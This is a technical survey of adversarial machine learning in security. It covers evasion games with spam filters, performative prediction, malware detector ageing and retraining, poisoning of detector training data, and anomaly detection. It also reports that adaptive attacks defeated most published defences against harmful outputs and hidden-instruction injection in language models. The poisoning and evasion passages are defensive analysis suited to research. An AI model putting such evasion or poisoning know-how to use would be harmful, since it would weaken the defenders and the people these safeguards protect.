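These results assume that each side knows what the other loses by each possible move and that the spammer doesn't expect the filter to account for evasion. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep responding to each other, the game never settled. Spammers added innocent-looking words until those words became signs of spam, then dropped them until they looked innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

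Spammers rarely know a filter's exact rule. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic, but they also present efficient algorithms that let an attacker learn enough about a linear filter to evade it. Keeping the rule secret therefore makes evasion harder but does not prevent it.

### Strategic classification

In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues study the same game for anyone who wants a favourable decision, including honest people. In one example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits children on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

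Suppose a family would pay up to the price of 200 books for a place at the school. If the school wants children from homes with more than 300 books, it should require 500. Families with more than 300 will buy the rest, and the others won't find it worthwhile. The rule selects the right children but makes many suitable families pay for useless books. In spam filtering, ordinary senders usually don't know that they need to adapt, so a stricter rule blocks them instead.

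The solution is this simple because the cost of a move depends only on one number for the starting point and another for the end point. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable, and prove that the best rule for them is a cut-off on the end point's number. They also prove that an algorithm can efficiently learn a nearly optimal cut-off from labelled examples. For costs in general, getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their algorithm outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

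### When retraining settles down

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, which covers any change in the data caused by using a model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges more interest as a result, and so makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes an optimal model, which has the lowest possible loss (the penalty that training is meant to minimise) on the data it produces, from a stable model, which would not change if it were retrained on the data it produces.

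For example, suppose a bank's fraud monitor predicts the average size of fraudulent payments and checks payments near that size most closely. Criminals respond by choosing other amounts. If the monitor predicts θ dollars, the average fraud becomes 900 − 0.5θ, and each retraining sets θ to the latest average. Starting from 900, the predictions go to 450, 675 and 562.50, and settle at 600. But if criminals respond twice as strongly, so that the average becomes 900 − θ, the predictions alternate between 900 and 0 forever.

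Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If the loss in the fraud example is squared error, γ equals β, so retraining converges when the response is less than one dollar for each dollar of change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three conditions on ε, γ and β fails.

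Better algorithms help only a little beyond this limit. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when ε is even slightly above γ/β, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which probably has no efficient algorithm.

Sometimes no stable model exists. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid both difficulties by choosing at random among models produced by a "no-regret" algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The resulting mixture is stable however the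 data respond.

A stable model can still be inaccurate. In the example with outcomes 0 and 1, a mixture of predictions just above and just below one half is stable, because half the outcomes are then 0 and half are 1, and no single prediction fits them better. But this mixture is no more informative than a coin toss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any available model, and retraining converges to that model in some of these cases. However, Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved, so retraining can work well against opponents who find it hard to adapt.

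The original theory also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data both times. An attacker who learns a new technique breaks this assumption, as does one who corrupts the data used for retraining. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the whole history of models, but their guarantee still compares models only on data that have already arrived.

### Repeating one mistake

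Attackers can break the independence assumption as well. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, considers an image classifier with an error rate of 2% and an attacker who may submit 10,000 images. The attacker tries ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes 50 attempts on average, and then submits that image 9,950 more times. The error rate over the whole attack is about 99.5%. For an error rate r and m submissions, it is

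(m − 1/r) / m

If a classifier has an ordinary error rate of r and its errors are independent, the chance that it misclassifies at least one of an attacker's m submissions approaches 100% as m grows, for any r above zero. To keep that chance down to 5% over 10,000 submissions, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of about one in 200,000.

The test score correctly measured the classifier's 2% error rate on independently drawn images, but the attacker's copies are not independent draws. The EMBER2024 detector missed 5.5% of malicious test files. A criminal who could try files at random from the same mix would therefore need about 18 attempts on average to find one that passes, and could then send it to every victim until the defender noticed.

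Goodfellow argues that no fixed model can prevent this. A model that refuses to answer doubtful cases makes fewer mistakes, but the attacker needs only one. A model that answers partly at random can still be wrong more than half the time on some inputs. He proposes models that keep changing while in use, and gives the deliberately simple example of a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to classify it a second time. This stops exact repetition, but it also turns away honest users who submit the same email, and attackers could vary the copies. It also fails if attackers have their own copy of the model and can collect many different mistakes in advance.

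The danger depends on how freely attackers can test their inputs. In one of Goodfellow's examples, an intruder has to fool a face recognition system while a guard watches, and each failed attempt risks arrest. A low average error rate helps in that case because it discourages people from trying. But someone who uploads fake images from anonymous accounts can test as many as they like and then spread one that passes.

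### Small changes and wholly new inputs

Much research on attacks against image classifiers is about adversarial examples, which are usually known inputs that have been slightly altered, such as a photograph with changes too small for people to notice. The main defence, adversarial training, adds correctly labelled altered images to the training set. Other methods prove that no alteration below a certain size can change the model's answer for a given image.

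Such a proof covers a small region around that image. A new input can lie outside every region the defender has checked, and the proof then gives no information about it. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) took images unlike anything in a classifier's training data and altered them slightly so that the classifier would assign them to a class of the attacker's choice. Against defended models, these attacks succeeded up to four times as often as attacks that started from familiar images.

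Detectors for unfamiliar inputs caught close to 85% of unaltered unfamiliar images but missed up to 99.8% of altered ones. These detectors assume that a classifier will have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and the alterations raised its confidence. Sehwag and colleagues found that adding a few of the altered images to the training set helped, even against kinds of unfamiliar image left out of training, so robustness can extend beyond the exact attacks used in training.

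In malware detection, an attacker has no reason to keep changes small and can rewrite a whole program as long as it still works. A detector that resists small changes to known files may do well against some variants, but that is little evidence that it would stop a novel attack. Adversarial training also doesn't prevent repeated mistakes. Goodfellow notes that it generally doesn't reduce errors on ordinary inputs and often increases them.

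### Defences against attackers who know about them

A defence's published score measures how well it performed against one set of attacks. If those attacks were designed without the defence in mind, the score may be a poor guide to how it will perform against attackers who design theirs around it. An adaptive evaluation tests the defence against such attackers by giving them full knowledge of how it works.

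Many defences have done badly in such tests. Sehwag and colleagues describe one, adversarial logit pairing, that was reported to protect classifiers trained on ImageNet. It lost almost all of that protection when other researchers let the attack search for longer. Two methods for detecting adversarial examples, feature squeezing and MagNet, also failed against nearly every attack in Sehwag and colleagues' own tests. Adversarial training did better. On two collections of small images, it gave useful protection against adaptive attackers who made only the kind of small change that the training had covered.

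*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve defences meant to stop language models from giving harmful answers or following instructions hidden in documents. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

The attackers in these evaluations were experts with time and good access to the defences. Their results show that a determined opponent could get past them, but not how many will try.

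### Do most attackers study the detector?

In *Outside the Closed World*, a paper on why learned detectors had seen so little use on real networks, Sommer and Paxson (2010) argue that most attackers are indiscriminate and do not study the detector. An operator who faces mainly such attackers has a problem closer to ordinary distribution shift, and a detector that a specialist could evade may still stop most of the attacks that arrive. The EMBER2024 files partly fit their account, since 12 large families supplied 34% of the malware.

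But indiscriminate attackers can benefit from someone else's study of a detector. Suppose it costs $10,000 to find a version of a program that passes a widely used detector, and each extra victim is worth $5. The work pays for itself after 2,000 victims. The person who did it can also sell copies to criminals who know nothing about detectors, and Goodfellow's argument about repetition then applies to all of them together. A small operator with an unusual detector is at less risk, because the same work would bring in fewer victims.

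Sommer and Paxson's argument therefore depends on the resources needed to prepare an attack, which have changed since 2010. Evidence from 2026, including reports the UK AI Security Institute published in April and May, suggests that AI systems are reducing the resources needed to find software vulnerabilities. Attackers who lacked the resources for this work before may now be able to do it, so operators should expect more attacks that exploit unknown flaws.

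This does not directly refute Sommer and Paxson. An attack through an unknown flaw can still use malware that a detector recognises, and finding a flaw in a program is a different task from finding an input that a detector misses. But in both tasks, the searcher can try many candidates and check which ones work, so cheap automated labour helps with both. It is reasonable to expect the cost of studying detectors to fall as well, but we can't tell by how much from evidence about vulnerabilities.

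Even a moderate fall in attackers' costs could matter. In the spam example, the second filter stops four-link spam only because removing three links costs 6 cents and delivery is worth 5. If an AI system could rewrite the messages so that removing each link cost 1.5 cents instead of 2, the total would fall to 4.5 cents, less than delivery is worth, and the filter's detection rate would drop from 70% to zero. Defenders can use the same systems to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, which would reduce the number of new attacks. But that helps only where someone installs the repairs, and it doesn't make the filter's rule any harder to evade.

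## How malware detectors age and what retraining recovers

When attackers change their programs to evade a detector, the defender can retrain it on newer examples. How much this helps depends on how quickly a detector loses accuracy and how long it takes to release an updated one. Researchers study both using large collections of dated files, training detectors on files from one period and testing them on files from later periods. For years, however, many published tests mixed the periods, and their high scores made malware detection look almost solved.

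### Training on the future

A common test, ten-fold cross-validation, divides a collection at random into ten parts. The learning program trains on nine parts and is scored on the tenth, and this repeats until each part has been the test set once. The method works well for i.i.d. examples. But suppose a malware family first appeared in June and the collection holds 100 of its members. In each round, about 90 will be in the training set and 10 in the test set, and the detector will recognise the 10 because they resemble the 90. A detector in use at the start of June would have had no members of the family to learn from.

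*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such tests overstate accuracy. It evaluated three published detectors on 129,728 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Drebin classifies an app by adding up weights for features such as the permissions it requests. MaMaDroid applies decision trees to patterns in how an app's functions call one another. The third is a neural network that uses Drebin's features.

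Papers on Android detectors had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, another name for the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is pulled toward the lower of precision and recall. With a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.20, F1 is 0.32, while their ordinary average is 0.49.

F1 also depends on the share of malware in the test set, because fewer harmless apps mean fewer false alarms and so higher precision. The 0.99 in MaMaDroid's paper came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious. Pendlebury and colleagues tried different combinations of dates and malware shares. In the cases below, they used the same share for training and testing. The last row shows the arithmetic result for a detector that flags every app.

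| Detector | Random split, 10% malware | Training before testing, 10% malware | Training before testing, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Flag every app | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.95 |

When the training apps were all older than the test apps, Drebin's score fell by a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. Raising the share of malware in the test set to 90% erased the drop, but a detector that flags every app would score about as well on that test set.

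### Three conditions for a realistic test

Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions. Every training file must be older than every test file. Harmless and malicious files must come from the same period, since a detector could otherwise tell them apart by age, for example by functions that exist only in newer versions of Android. The share of malware in the test set must match its share in actual use. Estimates of that share for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and they used 10%.

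They also proposed a measure of performance over time, the area under time (AUT). If a detector scores f₁, f₂, …, f_N in N successive months, then

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_(N−1) + f_N)/2] / (N − 1)

A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in successive months has an AUT of 0.7, and so does one that scores 0.7 every month. AUT makes detectors easy to compare but doesn't show whether they are getting worse.

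All three detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years. AUT for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for the neural network. MaMaDroid did worst, although it had the best published scores of the three.

MaMaDroid's original score was low partly because of ageing and partly because the detector flagged too few apps, a problem an operator can correct without new data. Its precision stayed fairly high as a result, but its recall averaged only 0.20. When the team increased the share of malware in the training data from 10% to 50%, missed malicious apps fell from 5,689 to 2,689 and AUT rose to 0.53, but false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160.

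In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps and continued the test to the end of 2018. With a random split, Drebin scored 0.85 and the neural network 0.84. When trained only on data from 2014, they had AUTs of 0.50 and 0.49 over the next 48 months, so the network had lost its earlier advantage. Drebin's yearly averages were 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, but the decline was uneven. Its three-month average was 0.31 early in the third year, rose to 0.55 late in the fourth, and fell to 0.14 in the final quarter.

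Such errors were also common in other research on machine learning for security. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias, where the data don't represent the conditions of use, was at least partly present in 90% of them. Data snooping, where a model trains on information that it would not have in practice, was at least partly present in 73%.

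Even when every test file is newer than the training files, a test can use knowledge from the future, because labels arrive later than files. The EMBER2024 training set ends on 21 September 2024, and its test set runs from the next day to 14 December. Joyce and colleagues looked up the final antivirus verdicts at least 90 days after each file appeared, so they could not have labelled the last training files until after the test period ended. An operator who waited for the same labels could not have used the detector on any of the test files when they appeared. Its score of 94.48% is therefore closer to what an operator with instant labels could expect.

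### Android over twelve years, Windows over two

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. About 37% are malicious. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014. The best on familiar data, a LightGBM detector, gave these results:

| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
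| December 2013 and December 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Some of the fall in F1 comes from a shortage of malware in the later data. Haque and colleagues found too little in several years, including 2017 and 2023 to 2025, to keep the classes balanced, and a smaller proportion of malware lowers precision. The share of malware missed doesn't depend on this balance, and it rose from under 2% to nearly two thirds. The initial results are also slightly too good, because the detector tested on apps from December 2013 was trained partly on apps from 2014.

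The false positive rate stayed low throughout. This is dangerous for an operator because false alarms are the errors that users report. If a detector misses more malware every year but raises no more false alarms, the operator has little reason to suspect a problem.

Time alone is a poor predictor of how much performance a detector loses. Scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, were higher from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018, and fell again between 2023 and 2024. Over 2016 and 2017, the detector's F1 had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. An operator could not have used results from those two years to predict when the detector would need replacing.

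Windows programs and PDF files seem to change more slowly. Kan and colleagues trained a detector on the first three months of EMBER's 2017 files and tested it on the next 21 months, where it had an AUT of 0.80. Its score dropped at the start of 2018, but that year's files were deliberately chosen to include more elusive malware, so the drop may have little to do with age. A PDF detector reached 0.97 over ten weeks in 2012, but that is too short a period to learn much about ageing.

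The choice of malware also matters. Kan and colleagues counted a Windows file as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it, which excludes most of the hard cases. Haque and colleagues required four, and requiring ten would have excluded 58% of their malware.

### Known families and new ones

A detector can lose accuracy because familiar malware changes or because unfamiliar malware arrives. Haque and colleagues found evidence of both. Only ten families appear in every year of their collection up to 2024. Most of these families' features changed little from year to year, but those of a few, such as umpay, changed abruptly around 2017 and 2018. The number of new families grew, as did the number of malicious apps with no known relatives.

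In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds of failure separately. They trained a decision-tree detector on files that had appeared by September 2019, using BODMAS, a collection of date-stamped Windows programs. Without retraining the detector, they measured how much malware it missed in each of the next twelve months. "New" families are those absent from the training data.

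| Month | Share of malware from new families | Missed, known families | Missed, new families |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 50.3% |
| January 2020 | 3.2% | 3.8% | 34.4% |
| April 2020 | 5.2% | 2.9% | 10.2% |
| July 2020 | 23.2% | 11.1% | 7.5% |
| September 2020 | 15.1% | 15.3% | 27.0% |

Multiplying each group's share of malware by its miss rate gives its contribution to the overall miss rate. In October 2019 the detector missed 5.2% of all malware, with 3.5 percentage points from known families and 1.7 from new ones. By September 2020 it missed 17.1%, with 13.0 points from known families and 4.1 from new ones. Known families account for about four fifths of the increase, even though the detector had a higher miss rate on new families in both months.

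New families were sometimes easier to catch than old ones, as in July, because a new family can have features that appeared in the detector's training data. The monthly figures are also based on few files. If October 2019 was an average-sized month, new families supplied only about 130 files, so the 50.3% is a rough estimate.

These results suggest that frequent retraining could recover much of the lost accuracy. By September 2020, most of the malware the detector missed belonged to families researchers had known for a year, and new samples of those families were available every month.

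### Noticing the change

Retraining is one stage in a longer process. Someone has to notice that the detector needs it, choose files to train on, label them as malicious or benign, train the new version and install it. Many operators don't check whether retraining is needed and instead retrain on a schedule. Others use a monitor that starts retraining only when it detects a change in the incoming files.

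In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared three monitors that detect drift without labels. One learns the region where most files lie and tracks the ratio of files outside it to files inside it. Another sorts successive batches into clusters and checks how well separated the clusters are. The third tests statistically whether two batches come from the same distribution. In experiments on 20 combinations of malware families, retraining when a monitor signaled drift gave about the same accuracy as retraining at regular intervals and required far fewer new models.

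According to the paper, monitors that track a detector's actual errors are more reliable. But they need correct labels for recent files, which an operator who relies on a detector usually doesn't have.

Monitors without labels can miss the changes that matter most. Suppose 1,000 apps a month request access to text messages and contacts, and ten of them are malicious. A year later, 1,000 apps a month still request this access, but honest developers have found other methods and 600 of the apps are malicious. The features look the same, so none of the three monitors raises an alarm while the detector passes 600 malicious apps a month instead of ten. This is concept drift in the strict sense, which a monitor can't detect from the features alone.

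Such monitors can also raise an alarm after a covariate shift, such as one that follows an update to a popular software library. Retraining may then be unnecessary, or it may help the detector with inputs that used to be rare, but an operator can't determine which from the monitor's output.

### Choosing and labelling examples

Labels are usually the most expensive part. Active learning reduces the cost by choosing which files to label. In the most common method, uncertainty sampling, analysts label the files about which the detector is least certain, and the detector trains again with these added. Pendlebury and colleagues measured the AUT of two detectors over 24 months when analysts labelled a fixed share of each month's apps:

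| Share labelled | Labels needed | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The first labels help the most. Labelling 1% of the apps gave Drebin more than half of the improvement from labelling all of them, and 5% gave it about 85%. Labelling more than 25% added almost nothing. Even with every label, neither detector reached its score from the random split, which was 0.91 for Drebin and 0.83 for MaMaDroid. Part of this gap exists because each detector is tested on a month's apps before it is trained on them.

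More labels continued to help over the longer period that Kan and colleagues studied. Labelling 1% of the apps over 48 months raised Drebin's AUT from 0.50 to 0.63, and labelling all 201,490 raised it to 0.79. The neural network's AUT rose from 0.49 to 0.65 with 1% labelled and to 0.82 with all of them labelled.

Uncertainty sampling can miss a new attack that looks so much like harmless software that the detector passes it with high confidence, so no analyst sees it. Labelling a random selection as well gives every file some chance of inspection. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, since Saul and colleagues report that, on BODMAS, random choice had worked about as well as more complex methods. But a random sample of 1% still misses most rare attacks. If ten copies of an attack arrive in a month, the sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one.

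Percentages also don't show how many files people must label. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, the 709 labels in their experiment would take about nine days. But Microsoft reported in 2025 that it blocked 4.5 million new malware files every day, according to Saul and colleagues. Labelling 1% of those by hand would require more than 500 such companies.

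Most labels come from automatic votes among antivirus products, which take little effort to collect but are slow to settle. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their collection in 2016 partly because earlier research had found that verdicts become stable only after about a year. Retraining on early verdicts teaches the detector some mistakes, especially about malware that the antivirus products missed at first. Waiting reduces these mistakes but leaves the detector out of date. A detector can also refuse to classify unfamiliar files and leave them to analysts.

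### Rules about behaviour

A defender might need fewer updates if the detector used features that attackers change less often. Most detectors described so far examine the contents of a file without running it. An attacker can change most of the features these detectors use by compressing the file, encrypting parts of it or adding useless code, and the program will still do the same damage. Trident, which Saul and colleagues built, also examines what a program does.

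The researchers collected reports from sandboxes, which are isolated machines that run a program and record its actions, such as the files it creates and the settings it changes. They first used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to classify 1,000 programs from these reports. It caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs, which would make it useless on a network where nearly all files are harmless. For example, it flagged a legitimate program that changed the computer's internet proxy settings.

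Saul and colleagues asked the model to write rules instead, because researchers can test a rule. It wrote 13,998 rules from 4,307 malicious programs. Each rule describes a suspicious action. The researchers discarded every rule that matched any of 7,006 harmless programs or failed to run properly, which left 8,648. Many of these described the same behaviour, so they grouped the rules into 2,396 clusters. They classify a program as harmless if it matches no rules and as malicious if it matches rules from more than six clusters. The model classifies the rest.

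In September 2020, a year after the training period, these rules and the model together missed 3.4% of malware from known families and 16.8% from new ones, while the decision tree missed 15.3% and 27.0%. Overall, the rules and model missed about 5.4% and the decision tree about 17.1%. Most of that difference came from known families, whose files had changed much more than their behaviour.

Behaviour also helped detect new families. The decision tree missed one of these, fynloski, but the rules caught it because it shared several actions with three families from the training period.

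Trident combines the decision tree, the rules and the language model by majority vote. Averaged over all twelve months, it performed slightly better than a decision tree retrained every month with labels for 1% of the previous month's files:

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Decision tree, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
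| Trident, never retrained | 96.4% | 0.03% |

This comparison may favour Gemini, because its training text ran up to January 2025 and may have described malware from 2020, whereas the decision tree's training data ended in September 2019. Saul and colleagues tested for this with malware that first appeared in 2026. Rules written from 4,307 of these programs caught 93.9% of another 589, about the same as the 94.2% that the rules alone had caught on BODMAS. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on memorised files, but weaker evidence about ageing, because the programs used to write and test the rules came from the same collection, not from successive periods. The team also had no new harmless programs, so the false positive rate on current software is unknown.

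Some malware recognises that it is in a sandbox and does nothing suspicious, and some crashes. Such programs produce nearly empty reports and make up most of what the rules missed. A run can also take five minutes or more. At five minutes each, running 4.5 million files a day would occupy about 15,600 sandboxes around the clock, so an operator would need a faster method for the easy cases.

### How much history to use

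An operator who retrains has to decide how far back the training data should go. Older files provide more examples, but they describe a world that has changed. Learning theory gives a rough formula for the error of a detector trained on the latest w files:

error ≈ √(d/w) + Δw

The first term is the error from having a limited sample. It is a simplified VC bound, where d measures the complexity of the hypothesis class, and it shrinks as w grows. In the second term, Δ is the most the distribution can change from one file to the next, measured by total variation distance. The oldest file in the window is w steps before the next file to arrive, so their distributions can differ by up to Δw.

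To find the best window, set the derivative with respect to w to zero:

−½·√d·w^(−3/2) + Δ = 0, so w = (d / 4Δ²)^(1/3)

With d = 10 and Δ equal to one in a million, w is about 13,600 files. The first term is 2.7% and the second 1.4%, for a total of about 4%. A window of 1,000 files would give about 10%, because the sample is too small. With a million files, the second term alone reaches 100%, so the formula gives no guarantee. These figures leave out constant factors and show only how the two terms trade off.

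At the best window, the total error is proportional to the cube root of dΔ. If the distribution changes eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the error doubles. Because Δ is the change per file, not per day, an operator who collects and labels eight times as many files each day reduces Δ to an eighth and halves the error. A company with millions of customers therefore has an advantage over a small one, even if both face the same attackers and use the same learning program.

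An operator seldom knows Δ, and the formula assumes that change is slow and steady. The LAMDA results, with their sudden drops and partial recoveries, fit this assumption poorly, and new attacks fit it even worse. If a novel attack starts one morning and makes up 1% of all files from then on, the distribution moves by 0.01 between two consecutive files, which is 10,000 times the assumed limit.

No choice of window solves this, because the latest 13,600 files contain no examples of the attack, and shortening the window only removes old files. After another 1,000 files there will be about ten examples. The program that trained the EMBER2024 detector needs at least 100 files for each leaf, so it could not give this attack its own leaf until about 10,000 new files had arrived, all correctly labelled.

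### The time before an update

Retraining can help only people whom the attack reaches after the update. How long people remain exposed before then depends on four delays: the time to obtain a copy of the attack, the time to label it correctly, the wait for the next retraining, and the time to test and install the new version. If an operator retrains every R days, the average wait for the next retraining is R/2 days.

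For example, suppose a copy reaches the operator after 3 days, reliable antivirus verdicts take another 30, monthly retraining adds an average wait of 15, and testing and installation take 2. The average exposure is 3 + 30 + 15 + 2 = 50 days. If the attack reaches 1,000 machines a day and the old detector misses half of the copies, as the BODMAS decision tree did with new families in its first month, 25,000 copies get through. If analysts instead label the file within a day, and the operator retrains daily and installs the result in half a day, the average exposure falls to 3 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5 days and 2,500 copies get through.

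The 30-day delay for verdicts is only an illustration. No antivirus product recognised the EMBER2024 challenge files at the first scan, but products did at a second scan 30 or more days later. The verdicts could have changed at any time between the two scans.

In the faster case, most of the remaining delay is the time until someone obtains a copy, and retraining more often can't shorten that. An attack that does all its damage on the first day is over before any update. An attack on a single organisation may never produce enough copies to learn from, and the victim may not notice it for months. A signature is usually faster than retraining against one known attack, since an analyst can write it from a single copy. Retraining is more useful against the variants that follow.

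### Corrupting the training data

Each update also gives attackers a chance to influence the detector, because some of the new training files come from them. Saul and colleagues describe how malware developers submit early versions of their programs to services such as VirusTotal, read the results and make changes until no antivirus product flags them. If the products still miss the final version when an operator collects labels, it enters the training set as a harmless file. The detector then learns to classify the program as safe, though the developers may not have intended this.

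Attackers can also do this on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. Suppose a leaf of a decision tree covers 110 malicious and 10 harmless training files. An attacker writes 400 harmless programs with the same features and uploads them. They are correctly labeled harmless. If all of them enter the training set, only 110 of the leaf's 520 files are malicious, and the next version of the detector will treat such files as probably safe. The attacker can then release malware with those features.

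Operators can limit the damage through how they collect data. Joyce and colleagues drew a fixed number of files at random each week and dropped near-copies. If 15,000 harmless files are drawn at random from 100,000 candidates, only about 60 of the attacker's 400 get in, and 61% of the leaf's files are still malicious. To have the same effect as before, the attacker would need to upload nearly 2,700 programs that differ from one another. That takes more work, though automated tools could do much of it.

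Methods that reduce labeling can make poisoning easier. With uncertainty sampling, an attacker can upload thousands of borderline files, so that analysts who label 80 files a day see little else. Detectors that retrain on their own predictions, like those in the *ADAPT* study, have no analyst to correct them, so a wrong prediction can become a training label for the next version. If a monitor starts retraining when files look different, an attacker can choose when that happens by uploading enough strange files.

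Trident's filter has a similar weakness if an operator updates its collection of harmless files. The filter discards any rule that matches even one harmless program, so an attacker who got a single program with a given behaviour into the collection could remove every rule that describes that behaviour.

Before installing a new version of a detector, an operator can test it on a fixed set of files whose labels analysts have checked. The test will show whether the detector has stopped recognising known attacks. But if the planted files have trained it to ignore features that no known attack uses, it will pass the test, and the gap will remain until someone exploits it.

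## Learning what is normal and flagging the rest

A detector can't learn from an attack that nobody has caught yet, however often an operator retrains it. But examples of normal activity are plentiful from the first day. An anomaly detector learns only from these, so in principle it could catch a new attack the first time an attacker tries it.

### Denning's premise

This approach assumes that attacks have characteristics that normal activity lacks, an idea the computer scientist Dorothy Denning introduced in 1987. IDES, an early detector that applied this idea, built a profile of each computer user from measurements such as login frequency, password failures, session length and resource use (Sommer and Paxson, 2010). A thief with a stolen password might stay logged in longer than the account's owner, and IDES could flag the difference without knowing how the thief got the password.

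An anomaly detector works only if future normal activity resembles past normal activity, whereas a malware classifier needs future attacks to resemble past ones. The detector's assumption is safer in some ways, because most employees aren't trying to act unpredictably and the operator can check it against new activity every day. If normal events are independent and their distribution stays the same, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the false positive rate in use can differ from the rate on a test set of normal events. It gives no limit on the share of new attacks that the detector misses, because there are no examples of them to test.

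Normal activity also changes. If a company installs a backup program that makes 5,000 unfamiliar connections a night, the detector may raise 5,000 false alarms. The version of IDES that Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues (1988) built therefore kept learning each user's patterns.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) notes that an attacker can exploit relearning to make the system treat illegitimate activity as normal. Suppose an alarm sounds when a user copies 20% more data than their daily average over the previous 30 days. A thief who copies 1% more each day stays about 16% above that average and never sets off the alarm, but after a year is copying nearly 38 times as much as on the first day.

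### Why normal traffic is hard to describe

By 2010 researchers had tried to detect anomalies in network traffic with statistical profiles, neural networks, clustering and many other methods. Yet Sommer and Paxson found hardly any learned detectors in use on real networks, where operators relied on signature tools such as Snort. They asked why machine learning had done so well at reading printed text, translating languages, recommending products and filtering spam, but not at detecting anomalies in network traffic.

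Sommer and Paxson first distinguish classification from outlier detection. A spam filter, which is a classifier, learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail and decides which of the two a new message resembles more. An anomaly detector learns only from examples of normal activity and treats everything else as suspect, which Sommer and Paxson call a closed-world assumption. They say it can work well if the model of normal activity is very precise or if mistakes do little harm. A shop can use a rough model because it loses little by recommending a dull book. A network operator usually lacks a very precise model and can't tolerate as many mistakes.

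A precise model of normal network traffic is hard to build because sessions differ enormously, from packet sizes to message contents. Averaging over longer periods helps less than one might expect. Sommer and Paxson illustrate this with an analysis by Leland and colleagues of traffic recorded on an office-type network in August 1989. The number of packets rose and fell in similar-looking bursts whether the researchers counted them over intervals of a hundredth of a second or 100 seconds.

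In such traffic, the variance of an average over m intervals is roughly proportional to

m^(−β), with β between 0 and 1

For independent intervals, β would be 1, and averaging over 100 intervals would cut the standard deviation to 10% of its original size. If β is 0.2, the same averaging cuts it only to 63%. This problem is separate from drift, because such a series can still be stationary, meaning the odds never change. Even then, a burst far above the average may be normal, and an alarm limit high enough to allow for such bursts will also miss many attacks.

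### An anomaly is not yet an attack

Suppose a laptop sends 40 gigabytes to an unfamiliar server at two in the morning. The transfer could be theft, a new backup service or someone sharing holiday videos. The detector correctly flags it as unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is harmful. Sommer and Paxson call this difference between a detector's output and its practical meaning the semantic gap.

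A signature alarm usually includes the name of the attack it matched, so an analyst knows what to look for. An anomaly score of 0.97 doesn't provide that information. Whether the flagged traffic is a problem may also depend on local rules that don't appear in the traffic. File sharing between students may be acceptable at a university, while the same connections at a bank would justify an investigation.

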